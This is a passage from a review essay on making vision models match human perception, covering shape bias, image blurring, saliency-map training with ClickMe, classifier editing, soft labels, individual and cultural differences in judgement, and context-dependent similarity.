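| Edge maps, then repainted | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles made networks more robust to corrupted images, and that shape bias was a by-product. Training on edge maps raised shape bias far above that of the ordinary network, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly, and the most robust network had one of the lower shape biases. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. It gave more shape answers, and it lost more accuracy when they shuffled patches of an image. By the usual formula it is less shape-biased, because it also gave more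 texture answers, but their conclusion holds on either measure.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) also treats such a case as a counterexample, and rejects a causal link between shape bias and robustness, at least for common corruptions. That may be too strong, because the edge-map result shows only that more shape bias is not enough for robustness, and some ways of using shape could still help. A network trained on thin outlines may depend on the fine lines that noise and blur destroy, whereas people can also use the overall form. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that shape bias and robustness can improve together when training images follow the development of human sight, starting out blurred. But here too the change to the images affects both properties, so the result does not show whether the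 increase in shape bias causes the increase in robustness.

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks already contain useful shape features. They froze a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal signals. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent, and adjusting them on repainted images raised shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 had increased shape bias much less, so the rebalancing may have to begin earlier in the network.

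### Blurring the test images

Another correction takes much less computation and leaves the network unchanged. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred images just before a trained model classified them. They used a Gaussian blur, a low-pass filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, removing fine detail while keeping the broad pattern. The best width was 2.5 pixels for images 224 pixels across.

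The idea came from Imagen, an image generator that held the record for human-like errors when used as a classifier. Other researchers had attributed this to its training as a generator. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, as blurring does. They tested both blurring and shrinking with OpenCLIP, which had never trained as a generator, on 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy images, silhouettes and sketches. The people used for comparison had seen the unblurred pictures for a fifth of a second.

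| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking or blurring the images was therefore enough to beat Imagen on error consistency, and blurring helped almost every other model Wolff and colleagues tried. They also searched for the best possible filter by gradient descent and found another low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. That figure is probably a little high because they fitted and tested the filter on the same images.

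Their explanation is that the eye and the early stages of vision also filter out fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked almost as well as the best blur, at 0.365. If they are right, part of the gap between people and models came from the input, and the model's learned rules needed no correction. They did not test longer viewing, when people move their eyes and take in more detail.

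This result is useful for modelling what people see at a glance. It is less helpful to the argument that using human cues prevents failures, because accuracy on the altered pictures fell by six points, to the human level. Wolff and colleagues think some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since a model more accurate than people has to use information that people don't.

Blurring also makes shape bias harder to interpret. The network trained on repainted images became more sensitive to blur, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this may be because it relied on sharp edges. OpenCLIP reached a human-like shape bias after blurring removed the sharp edges from its input images. Both corrections raise the shape-bias score, but they are very unlikely to do so through the same cue.

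### Texture or local shape

The conflict test forces a choice between two cues, and a model's answer may follow the more prominent one even if the model does not depend on it in ordinary photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. The study used 800 photographs and 20 people. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges suppressed texture. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted the shapes of parts.

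An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without overall shape, but only 28 per cent when shuffling on the finer grid broke up local shapes. In that last condition, people kept 76 per cent, ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 per cent, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent. These results suggest that the ordinary ResNet-50's main weakness was its dependence on small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, however, which could account for some of its lost accuracy. Models trained on images and text came closest to people overall.

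Burgert and colleagues also point out that people in the original conflict test answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. Their own participants chose from written names but saw no conflicting images, so the size of any such bias remains unknown.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the original hybrids. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore exist because the textures were hard to identify. Shape bias also does not measure how often a model recognises either cue, so Kim and colleagues propose reporting sensitivity to each cue separately, using clearer pictures that contain one cue at a time.

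Even a clean measure of whether a model relies on shape or texture would not fully capture how it uses shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared 86 networks on their sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together, and shape bias did not fully explain the differences.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

Changing the images works for cues that an image filter can remove. When the wrong cue is a particular region, such as a watermark, engineers can correct the model through the loss instead. This requires an importance map, which measures how much the model's answer depends on each pixel. The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. If the score is 3a + 0.5b for pixels a and b, the map is 3 at a and 0.5 at b.

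Ross and colleagues ask someone to mark the irrelevant pixels and penalise the model for depending on them:

L = L_class + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

L_class is the usual loss for wrong labels. A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, x_nd is the pixel's value, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. The last term discourages large weights θ. Suppose the derivative is 0.5 at an unmarked pixel and 2 at a marked one. The unmarked pixel adds nothing, so the penalty is λ₁ × 2², and the model can lower it only by depending less on the marked pixel.

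One test of the method used a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. A small network scored 99.6 per cent on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images. With the original digits, its test accuracy was 96 per cent, and penalising the network for relying on the squares restored its accuracy to about that level. In a simpler task with two equally good rules, marking 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other.

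This method still requires someone to know which pixels are irrelevant. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues train one network, train the next not to rely on the pixels that most influenced the first, and repeat. An expert can then choose among networks that are accurate for different reasons. In the grey-square experiment, the second network recovered normal accuracy. These experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards and a cue planted in a known place.

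### ClickMe and the neural harmonizer

Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on wrong regions but did not reward reliance on right ones, because a gradient can be close to zero even at pixels that matter when a model is confident. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a model's whole map of important pixels towards a human one.

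The human maps come from ClickMe, an online game. A player picks out the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and a neural network, VGG16, tries to name the object as quickly as possible from those parts alone. Each map gives the probability that a player clicked each pixel, and there are maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, and little of the background.

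Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks by the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human maps. They divided this by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38 per cent. More accurate networks scored lower, including ConvNeXt, which scored 22 per cent despite having the highest ImageNet accuracy (85.8 per cent). As a control, they used the average human map, which peaks near the centre, as the prediction for every picture. Only 42 networks beat it.

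Their training method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where g is the model's importance map and φ the human one. Pᵢ produces copies of a map at several sizes, from full detail to very coarse, so that the two maps have to agree on the general area as well as the exact pixels. The function z rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign turns negative values into 0, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.

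Rescaling turns a model's map of 0, 1 and 5 into −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and setting the negatives to zero leaves 0, 0 and 1.39. A map of 0, 10 and 50 gives the same result, so small gradients are no longer a problem. A human map of 6, 0 and 0 becomes 1.41, 0 and 0, and the distance between the two processed maps is about 1.98. Moving the model's peak to the first pixel would reduce that distance to about 0.03.

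A vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while a fourth network improved in agreement but hardly at all in accuracy. Fel and colleagues confirmed that their training recipe alone did not raise the accuracy of ResNet-50 or VGG16 above published figures. For the transformer, some of the 4-point gain could come from the recipe.

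Newer classifiers have not closed this gap by themselves. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined a larger collection of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy on ImageNet. Agreement with ClickMe maps peaked with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, then fell as accuracy rose. The more accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and other context. The collection's most accurate models date from about 2023, so the trend may not extend to current vision-language models.

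Burgert and colleagues found newer networks more like people, which seems to conflict with this, but they measured which kinds of damage a model tolerates, and a model can tolerate the loss of a cue because it also uses the background. The training objective also matters. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of one design with different weightings of two goals, predicting labels and modelling the images themselves. Agreement with ClickMe maps and shape bias were both highest when the two goals were mixed.

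### Clicks, maps and what they miss

Players in ClickMe choose regions deliberately, and people may not recognise objects by the parts they would point to. The players were also helping VGG16, so they could have learned which parts helped that network. An earlier game, Clicktionary, avoids the second problem by pairing two people. It covers only 200 images, but on those images too, the more accurate networks agreed less with people and the harmonizer improved agreement.

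Fel and colleagues also tested whether the chosen parts help people. They showed 199 participants the 200 Clicktionary images with between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. Accuracy rose with the share of visible pixels similarly for people and the harmonised transformer, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the image to do as well. Since the harmonizer had not trained the transformer on these decisions, this is the best evidence that it changes more than the map. The experiment doesn't show that people rely on the same parts when the whole picture is visible, because it revealed only parts that players had already chosen.

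In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models with masks of the regions that experts considered important. Training with these masks improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the models whose saliency maps moved closest to the experts' regions were not reliably the ones that improved. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of a failure may have no particular location. For example, a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter affects the whole image, so there is no specific region for experts to mark.

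A map also cannot separate cues that share the same pixels. A cat's shape and fur are in the same place, so a network could match the ClickMe map perfectly and still classify the cat by its fur. Repainting the images would remove the fur as a cue, but the network could still use the sofa underneath the cat. The two kinds of training might therefore work better together than alone.

### Editing the rule for a concept

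An engineer who knows which cue is wrong can also change it inside a trained network. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited a classifier that failed on vehicles in snow so that it treated a snowy road as an ordinary one. They needed only one example, a photograph of a police van paired with a copy in which they had replaced the road with snow.

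The edit changes the weights W of one layer. Let k* be the network's representation of the snowy road just before that layer, and v* its representation of the ordinary road just after it. The edited layer should turn k* into v*, so the method minimises the sum of ‖v* − f(k*; W′)‖ over the relevant positions in the image, where f is the layer and

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the snowy-road representations, C summarises how the layer's other inputs vary, and Λ is learned. This form keeps the effect on other concepts small. In the simplest case, the original layer leaves its input unchanged, snow is (1, 0) and road is (0, 1). The edited layer maps both to (0, 1).

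The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the example had shown only a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. In a second test, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made a CLIP model label household objects as iPods. An edit that made the model treat the word as a blank area removed all of these errors. Fine-tuning could also remove many of them, but it made the model less accurate on other images, such as pictures of real iPods.

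Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on many artificial changes, such as giving cars wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often corrected more than 20 per cent of the errors in other classes, while fine-tuning usually added errors there. The networks are now old, but the results show that editing taught them about the concept, not just about the class in the example as fine-tuning did.

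Nobody compared the edited networks with people, so the only link to human cues is the designer's belief that snow should not matter. That belief suits vehicles better than some other classes. Of 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, the edited network misclassified three that it had classified correctly before the edit. Santurkar and colleagues warn against such an edit where snow is essential to recognising the object.

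## The view that there is no single human judgement to match

ClickMe combines the clicks of many players into one map, and NIGHTS keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agreed. Both produce a single set of judgements from many observers, which may not match the judgements of any one person. If half the visitors to a gallery score an abstract painting 90 out of 100 and the other half score it 10, a model trained on the average would predict 50, which is 40 points off for every visitor.

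On this view, anyone who wants a model to match human judgement has to specify whose judgement it should match and in what context.

### Similar in what respect

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Goodman (1972) argued that calling two things similar means little until someone adds in what respect. Any two things have some property in common, and no two things have all their properties in common, so neither test separates similar things from dissimilar ones. Counting shared properties does not help either if a property is just a set of things, because every pair then shares the same number of properties. In a world containing only a fox, a starfish and a cat, the fox and the cat belong together in two sets, the pair itself and the set of all three animals. The same is true of the other two pairs. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² sets.

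Some things are more alike than others only once someone decides which properties matter, and this varies with the person and the occasion. One of Goodman's examples works as an odd-one-out task. One glass holds water, another holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The red water is the odd one out by colour, but for a thirsty person it is the acid.

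The counting argument treats every arbitrary set as a property, which people don't do. They also agree far more often than chance when nobody tells them what to compare, as the THINGS judgements show.

Goodman accepts that laboratory comparisons of, for example, colours can provide a standard measure of similarity if different methods give closely matching results. But he argues that experimenters create this standard rather than discover it, because there is no stable everyday judgement to check it against. By the same reasoning, THINGS records how people group objects when they see three at a time in a paid task. These judgements are a legitimate target, but they are not the only human judgements of how similar a fox is to a cat.

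### Direction and context

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Tversky (1977) tested whether people judge similarity to be the same in both directions, as distance and cosine similarity are. Tversky gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries, with each pair in the opposite order for the second group, and asked how similar the first country was to the second. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first, as when students rated how similar North Korea is to China.

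The effect also appeared with simple shapes. Thirty-two people saw two block letters in quick succession, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and said whether the letters were the same. They mistook a simpler letter for a standard that included it, such as F for E, 17.1 per cent of the time. They made the opposite mistake 12.4 per cent of the time.

Tversky explained these results by treating each object as a set of features:

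S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the features of a and b. The first term measures the features they share, the second measures those only a has, and the third measures those only b has. The function f gives more weight to prominent features. When people judge how similar a is to b, they attend more to a, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 4 for the features North Korea and China share, 1 for those only North Korea has, and 3 for those only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.6. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.4.

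Tversky also reported that people's similarity judgements depend on the other options. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent of people chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Tversky attributed the change to people grouping Sweden and Norway together as Nordic countries, which left Austria with Hungary.

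This result is weaker than it looks, because Norway may have taken votes from Sweden. Together they received 40 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Sweden alone, so vote-splitting could explain most of the change. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments and found an average effect of 4.75 per cent. Once they ruled out vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect. The evidence on direction is also mixed. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, used a more varied set of items and found no reliable asymmetry in rated similarity in their first two experiments, although some other measures showed one.

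*Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) provides better evidence that context matters. People reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed embedding can reproduce this pattern, because the first two judgements require A to be closer to the target than C is, which contradicts the third.

The wording of the question may also affect the answer. In one of Tversky's experiments, 67 per cent of one group judged West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70 per cent of another group judged the two Germanys more different. Tversky suggested that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and to distinguishing features when they judge difference. If this is also true of pictures, asking for the odd one out and asking for the most similar pair could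 produce different answers about the same three images, but the usual formula for a model's choice does not distinguish between the two questions.

### Disagreement about one image

People can also disagree about what a picture shows. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recorded these disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. They collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck, with about 51 people labelling each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each category.

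For one image, the training loss is

L = −Σ_c p_c ln q_c

where p_c is the share of people who chose category c and q_c is the network's probability for it. Like AligNet's loss, it is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on soft labels and on ordinary ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of less typical examples, in which a zebra counted as a horse. Soft labels also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

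After further training on ordinary labels, a VGG network's mismatch with the human answers (the loss above) was 0.54. It was 0.42 with soft labels set by category and 0.34 with a separate soft label for each image. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from information about which categories people tend to confuse, and the rest from information about individual images, such as a cat that looks like a dog.

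Collecting many labels also corrects mistakes in the original ones, which could raise accuracy even if soft labels had no benefit of their own. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects by comparing networks trained on the original labels, on new majority labels and on soft labels. The images were handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous digits that another group had generated with a neural network. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3 per cent of the handwritten digits and 33 per cent of the generated ones.

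The table gives the results for LeNet, the most accurate of their three networks, on images the annotators disagreed on. The two middle columns show changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the KL divergence between the human answers and the network's probabilities, where lower is better.

| Digits | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels | Divergence: original, majority, soft |
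|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | −0.2 | +2.9 | 2.21, 1.66, 0.67 |
| Generated | +4.4 | +4.4 | 1.61, 0.91, 0.48 |

Soft labels therefore help even after the mistakes are gone, but they improve the network's uncertainty more than its accuracy. Some of that improvement is expected, because the soft-label networks were trained on the kind of human probabilities that the test uses as its standard. On handwritten digits that the annotators agreed on, the three kinds of label produced almost the same divergence. Pavlovic and colleagues used simple digits and small networks, and they warn against assuming that photographs would give similar results.

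Engineers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) covers methods that adjust a finished classifier's probabilities so that an answer given with 70 per cent confidence should match a randomly chosen annotator about 70 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10H, one method that needs only the most common label for each image reduced the average gap between confidence and agreement from 4.29 to 1.57 per cent for ResNet-50. Engineers who only want more realistic confidence may therefore not need to collect dozens of labels per image.

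Even for handwritten digits, whose reading counts depends on the task. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a writer may intend a 7 that most readers take for a 1. A system that sorts post should recover what the writer meant, while one that checks whether a sign is legible should predict what readers will see. A soft label describes readers' judgements, so it would be the wrong target for sorting post.

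### Differences between individuals

A soft label does not record who gave which answer, so it cannot show whether people differ in consistent ways. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) tested whether such differences follow a pattern, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Most of the data concern faces, artworks and photographs, and one dataset contains ratings of jokes.

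Higashi's model represents each item by eight numbers that are the same for everyone. A small network summarises a few of a person's judgements in four more numbers, which the model uses to predict that person's other judgements. The four versions of the model differ in how much they allow people to vary.

| Version | How people can differ |
|---|---|
| D0 | Not at all |
| D1 | In how much each dimension matters to them |
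| D2 | Also in which end of a dimension they prefer |
| D3 | Also in reactions to particular items that the shared dimensions do not explain |

Suppose one dimension runs from abstract to figurative painting, and the population's weight on it is 1, a preference for figurative work. A person with a weight of 0.2 or 3 has a weaker or stronger version of the same preference, which D1 can represent. A person with a weight of −1 prefers abstract work, the opposite of the average, so representing that person's preference requires D2.

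For faces, D1 was enough. In one dataset, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen according to how similar their personalities seemed. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.295 using the population average and 0.338 with D1. Allowing reversals raised it only to 0.341, an increase within the margin of error. In another dataset, 60 people each rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces, and none had weights that, overall, pointed away from the population's.

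For artworks, the model had to allow reversals, where a person's weight on a dimension has the opposite sign to the population's. With 100 ratings per person, the correlation was 0.432 for D0, 0.554 for D1 and 0.575 for D2. On the main dimension, from abstract to figurative, 28 per cent of raters were reversed. The weights formed a single peak that extended past zero, so these raters were not a separate group. The population's weight was 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution centred there would put about 27 per cent of people on the other side of zero.

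The 28 per cent figure depends on who the raters were as well as on the paintings. By a stricter measure, which compares all of a person's weights with the population's, 9.6 per cent of the raters had weights that pointed the opposite way. Among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, only 3.1 per cent did. Higashi notes that the two samples might differ in culture, age, recruitment or rating scale, and that the data can't show which is responsible.

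These are mostly judgements of taste or of faces, and someone who dislikes abstract art can still agree with everyone else about which paintings are abstract. Such judgements are therefore weak evidence about how people identify or group ordinary objects. The most relevant evidence for objects is that people repeat their own choices on THINGS more often than they agree with one another. This suggests lasting differences between people, but nobody has shown whether people differ in emphasis or direction.

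Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, studied everyday scenes, but with only eight people, who each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers weighted the 1,792 numbers in a DreamSim embedding, much as Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had weighted VGG's, but with separate weights for each person. A penalty kept the weights close to 1, so that fitting to a few thousand pairs of images would not change DreamSim too much. On photographs left out of the fitting, the model's average correlation with a person's own arrangement rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and it rose for all eight. Part of the gain may come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task rather than to the person. But people whose arrangements were more alike tended to have more similar personalised models, so the weights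 did capture something individual.

The eight people had also looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. Pictures that a person placed close together tended to produce similar brain responses in that person, with an average correlation of 0.146. But people who arranged the pictures alike did not have more similar patterns of brain response (the correlation was −0.19, not statistically different from zero). Eight people are too few to rule out a link, but the result is no evidence that brain scans can replace asking people for their judgements.

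### Differences between cultures

Averaging judgements from more people in one group will not reveal whether other groups see the same picture differently. The best-known evidence for such differences comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length seem unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. According to Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?*, researchers found that San people in southern Africa saw the lines as almost identical in length. Small samples of Suku people in Angola and Bété people in Ivory Coast experienced little or no illusion.

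The usual explanation was that people who grow up among straight walls and square corners learn to read such angles as signs of depth. Amir and Firestone (2025) reject this explanation in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, they point out that the illusion still works with curved lines, and even with dots in place of lines. This counts against the explanation, but it does not show that all groups see the illusion equally strongly.

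In newer fieldwork, researchers compared people from Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, using more kinds of illusion than all earlier work of this type combined. They reported large differences, including in the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to tilt. The broader dispute over whether culture affects vision is therefore open again, and the Müller-Lyer illusion alone is a poor basis for claims on either side.

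The answer matters for a system meant to predict what viewers will see, but not for one that measures lengths, because the two lines are equal whoever looks at them. Similarity datasets built around English speakers, such as THINGS and Levels, cannot provide the answer, because high agreement within that group does not rule out large differences outside it.

### Choosing whose votes count

One response is to decide openly whose answers should count. In jury learning, a method developed for tasks such as judging whether online comments are toxic, a model learns to predict how each annotator would answer. The engineer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system combines its members' predicted answers.

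In a hypothetical labelling task, 90 per cent of people who wear abayas label a photograph of one correctly, while 80 per cent of other people call it a cloak and the rest call it an abaya. In a pool of 95 non-wearers and 5 wearers, "abaya" gets about 24 per cent of the expected votes and "cloak" wins. On a jury with six members from each group, "abaya" gets 6.6 of the 12 expected votes and wins. The engineer still has to decide who belongs on the jury, but makes that choice explicitly instead of leaving it to who happened to sign up for the task.

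Choosing jurors by age, sex or race may not capture the differences that matter. Higashi found that the numbers summarising a person's judgements predicted their preferences well but their demographic group poorly. In the data on attractiveness, these numbers explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much people preferred male or female faces. But they correctly predicted which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a person belonged to only 33 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The abaya example is different because experience with the garment directly affects the answer.

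If there is only one user, the engineer can fit the model to that person instead of using a jury. Higashi's method needs only 10 to 20 judgements from the person, because it has already learned from other people how judgements tend to vary. With 20 ratings from a person, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of other faces rose from 0.590 to 0.622. With 20 odd-one-out choices, accuracy on a person's other choices about faces rose from 58.8 to 65.0 per cent. The personal model predicted these choices better than the majority vote of about 23 other people did, so the noise ceiling used elsewhere limits only models that give everyone the same answer.

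These gains are modest. A personal model copies its user's mistakes along with their preferences, and it could reveal more about them than they intended. Higashi released the code but not the individual profiles, because they could be misused in hiring or surveillance.

### Similarity that depends on context

Weights can also change with the situation. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model whose similarities depend on an extra image that serves as context. The model first applies a learned linear transform to each image's embedding and rescales the result to length 1. It then calculates

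s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ

where x̃ᵢ and x̃ⱼ are the transformed embeddings and A_c is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context image c. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Training works much as in gLocal, with penalties that keep both the transform and A_c close to the identity.

Their main example has a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When the context image shows a deer, people pick the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model.

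A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each embedding has one number for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (0.6, 0.8). If the deer doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the similarities change as follows:

| Pair | No context | Deer as context |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, horse and cart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
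| Canoe, horse and cart | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dog, canoe | 0 | 0 |

The most similar pair changes from the canoe and the cart to the dog and the cart, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

Born and colleagues tested the method on three models and their AligNet versions. The middle column shows accuracy after fitting only the transform, which does not take context into account.

| Model | Original (per cent) | Transform only (per cent) | With context (per cent) |
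|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, AligNet version | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, AligNet version | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT (ImageNet classifier) | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, AligNet version | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Their abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 15 per cent. The full results show relative gains of 11 to 17 per cent over the transform alone, or 7 to 10 percentage points.

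These gains are hard to interpret because of how the data were produced. People saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They did not choose an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets by combining the two chosen images with an unchosen one, which they counted as the odd one out. The "context" is the central image, so the correct answer is always the image that the person did not pick as similar to it.

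A model without access to the central image is therefore at a disadvantage. A simple model could pick whichever of the three images is least similar to the central one, and in the example it would also choose the canoe. Born and colleagues did not compare their method with such a model. They acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the third, which the participants were not asked to judge. The results show that the central image helps predict the answer, but not that it changes how similar the other images seem to one another.

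### How often people agree

One objection is that people agree about most everyday images, so a single target is usually good enough. Peterson and colleagues lend this some support, since they used small, blurry photographs because people make so few mistakes on sharp pictures of clearly distinct categories that they would have learned little from a modest number of answers. Pavlovic and colleagues found that annotators were unanimous on 60 per cent of the handwritten digits, and that the majority confirmed the original label on about 97 per cent.

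I think the objection succeeds for naming clear objects. Nearly everyone will accept the majority label, and soft labels have added only a few points of accuracy even on difficult images. Soft labels are more useful where a system has to predict when people would be unsure.

The objection is much weaker for similarity judgements. People mostly agree on the class-boundary triplets in Levels, but about a third of them depart from the most common answer on THINGS. Even where people disagree, an average can be a reasonable compromise if they differ only in emphasis, as they seem to with faces. It fails when many people tend to judge the opposite way, as the raters of artworks did.

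Engineers therefore have to measure disagreement for each task and group of users. Peterson and colleagues used about 50 labels per image, but Pavlovic and colleagues obtained their improvements with about six. An engineer could collect about six labels per image for a sample of images before deciding whether one target is enough, as long as the annotators resemble the people who will use the system.

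## The view that the question asked sets the target: prompting and visual illusions

A person can correctly give different answers about the same picture, depending on the question. Someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal will still say that one looks longer. A model that gave the same answer to "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is longer?" would therefore be wrong about one of them. On this view, engineers should not build a single target into a model. The model should be able to give either answer, and the user's words should decide which one counts as correct.

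Questions about how things look and questions about how they actually are both have practical uses. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. An engineer planning such markings needs to know how the road will look, while a surveyor needs to know how wide it is. Prompting also lets a user change the target without collecting judgements or retraining anything, but it only works if the model's answers follow the wording of the question.

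### Asking for shape or texture

Gavrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the question on texture-shape hybrids, such as the cat with elephant skin. Their neutral prompt was "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 categories. The biased prompts replaced the question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". Asking for the texture changed the answers more than asking for the shape, which often had little effect. Most of the models started with a shape bias of around 60 per cent, so the shape prompt had room to increase it.

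Replacing "shape" and "texture" with synonyms from a thesaurus also steered the answers to some degree. The synonyms for "texture" gave more varied results, partly because some, such as "taste", make no sense for a picture.

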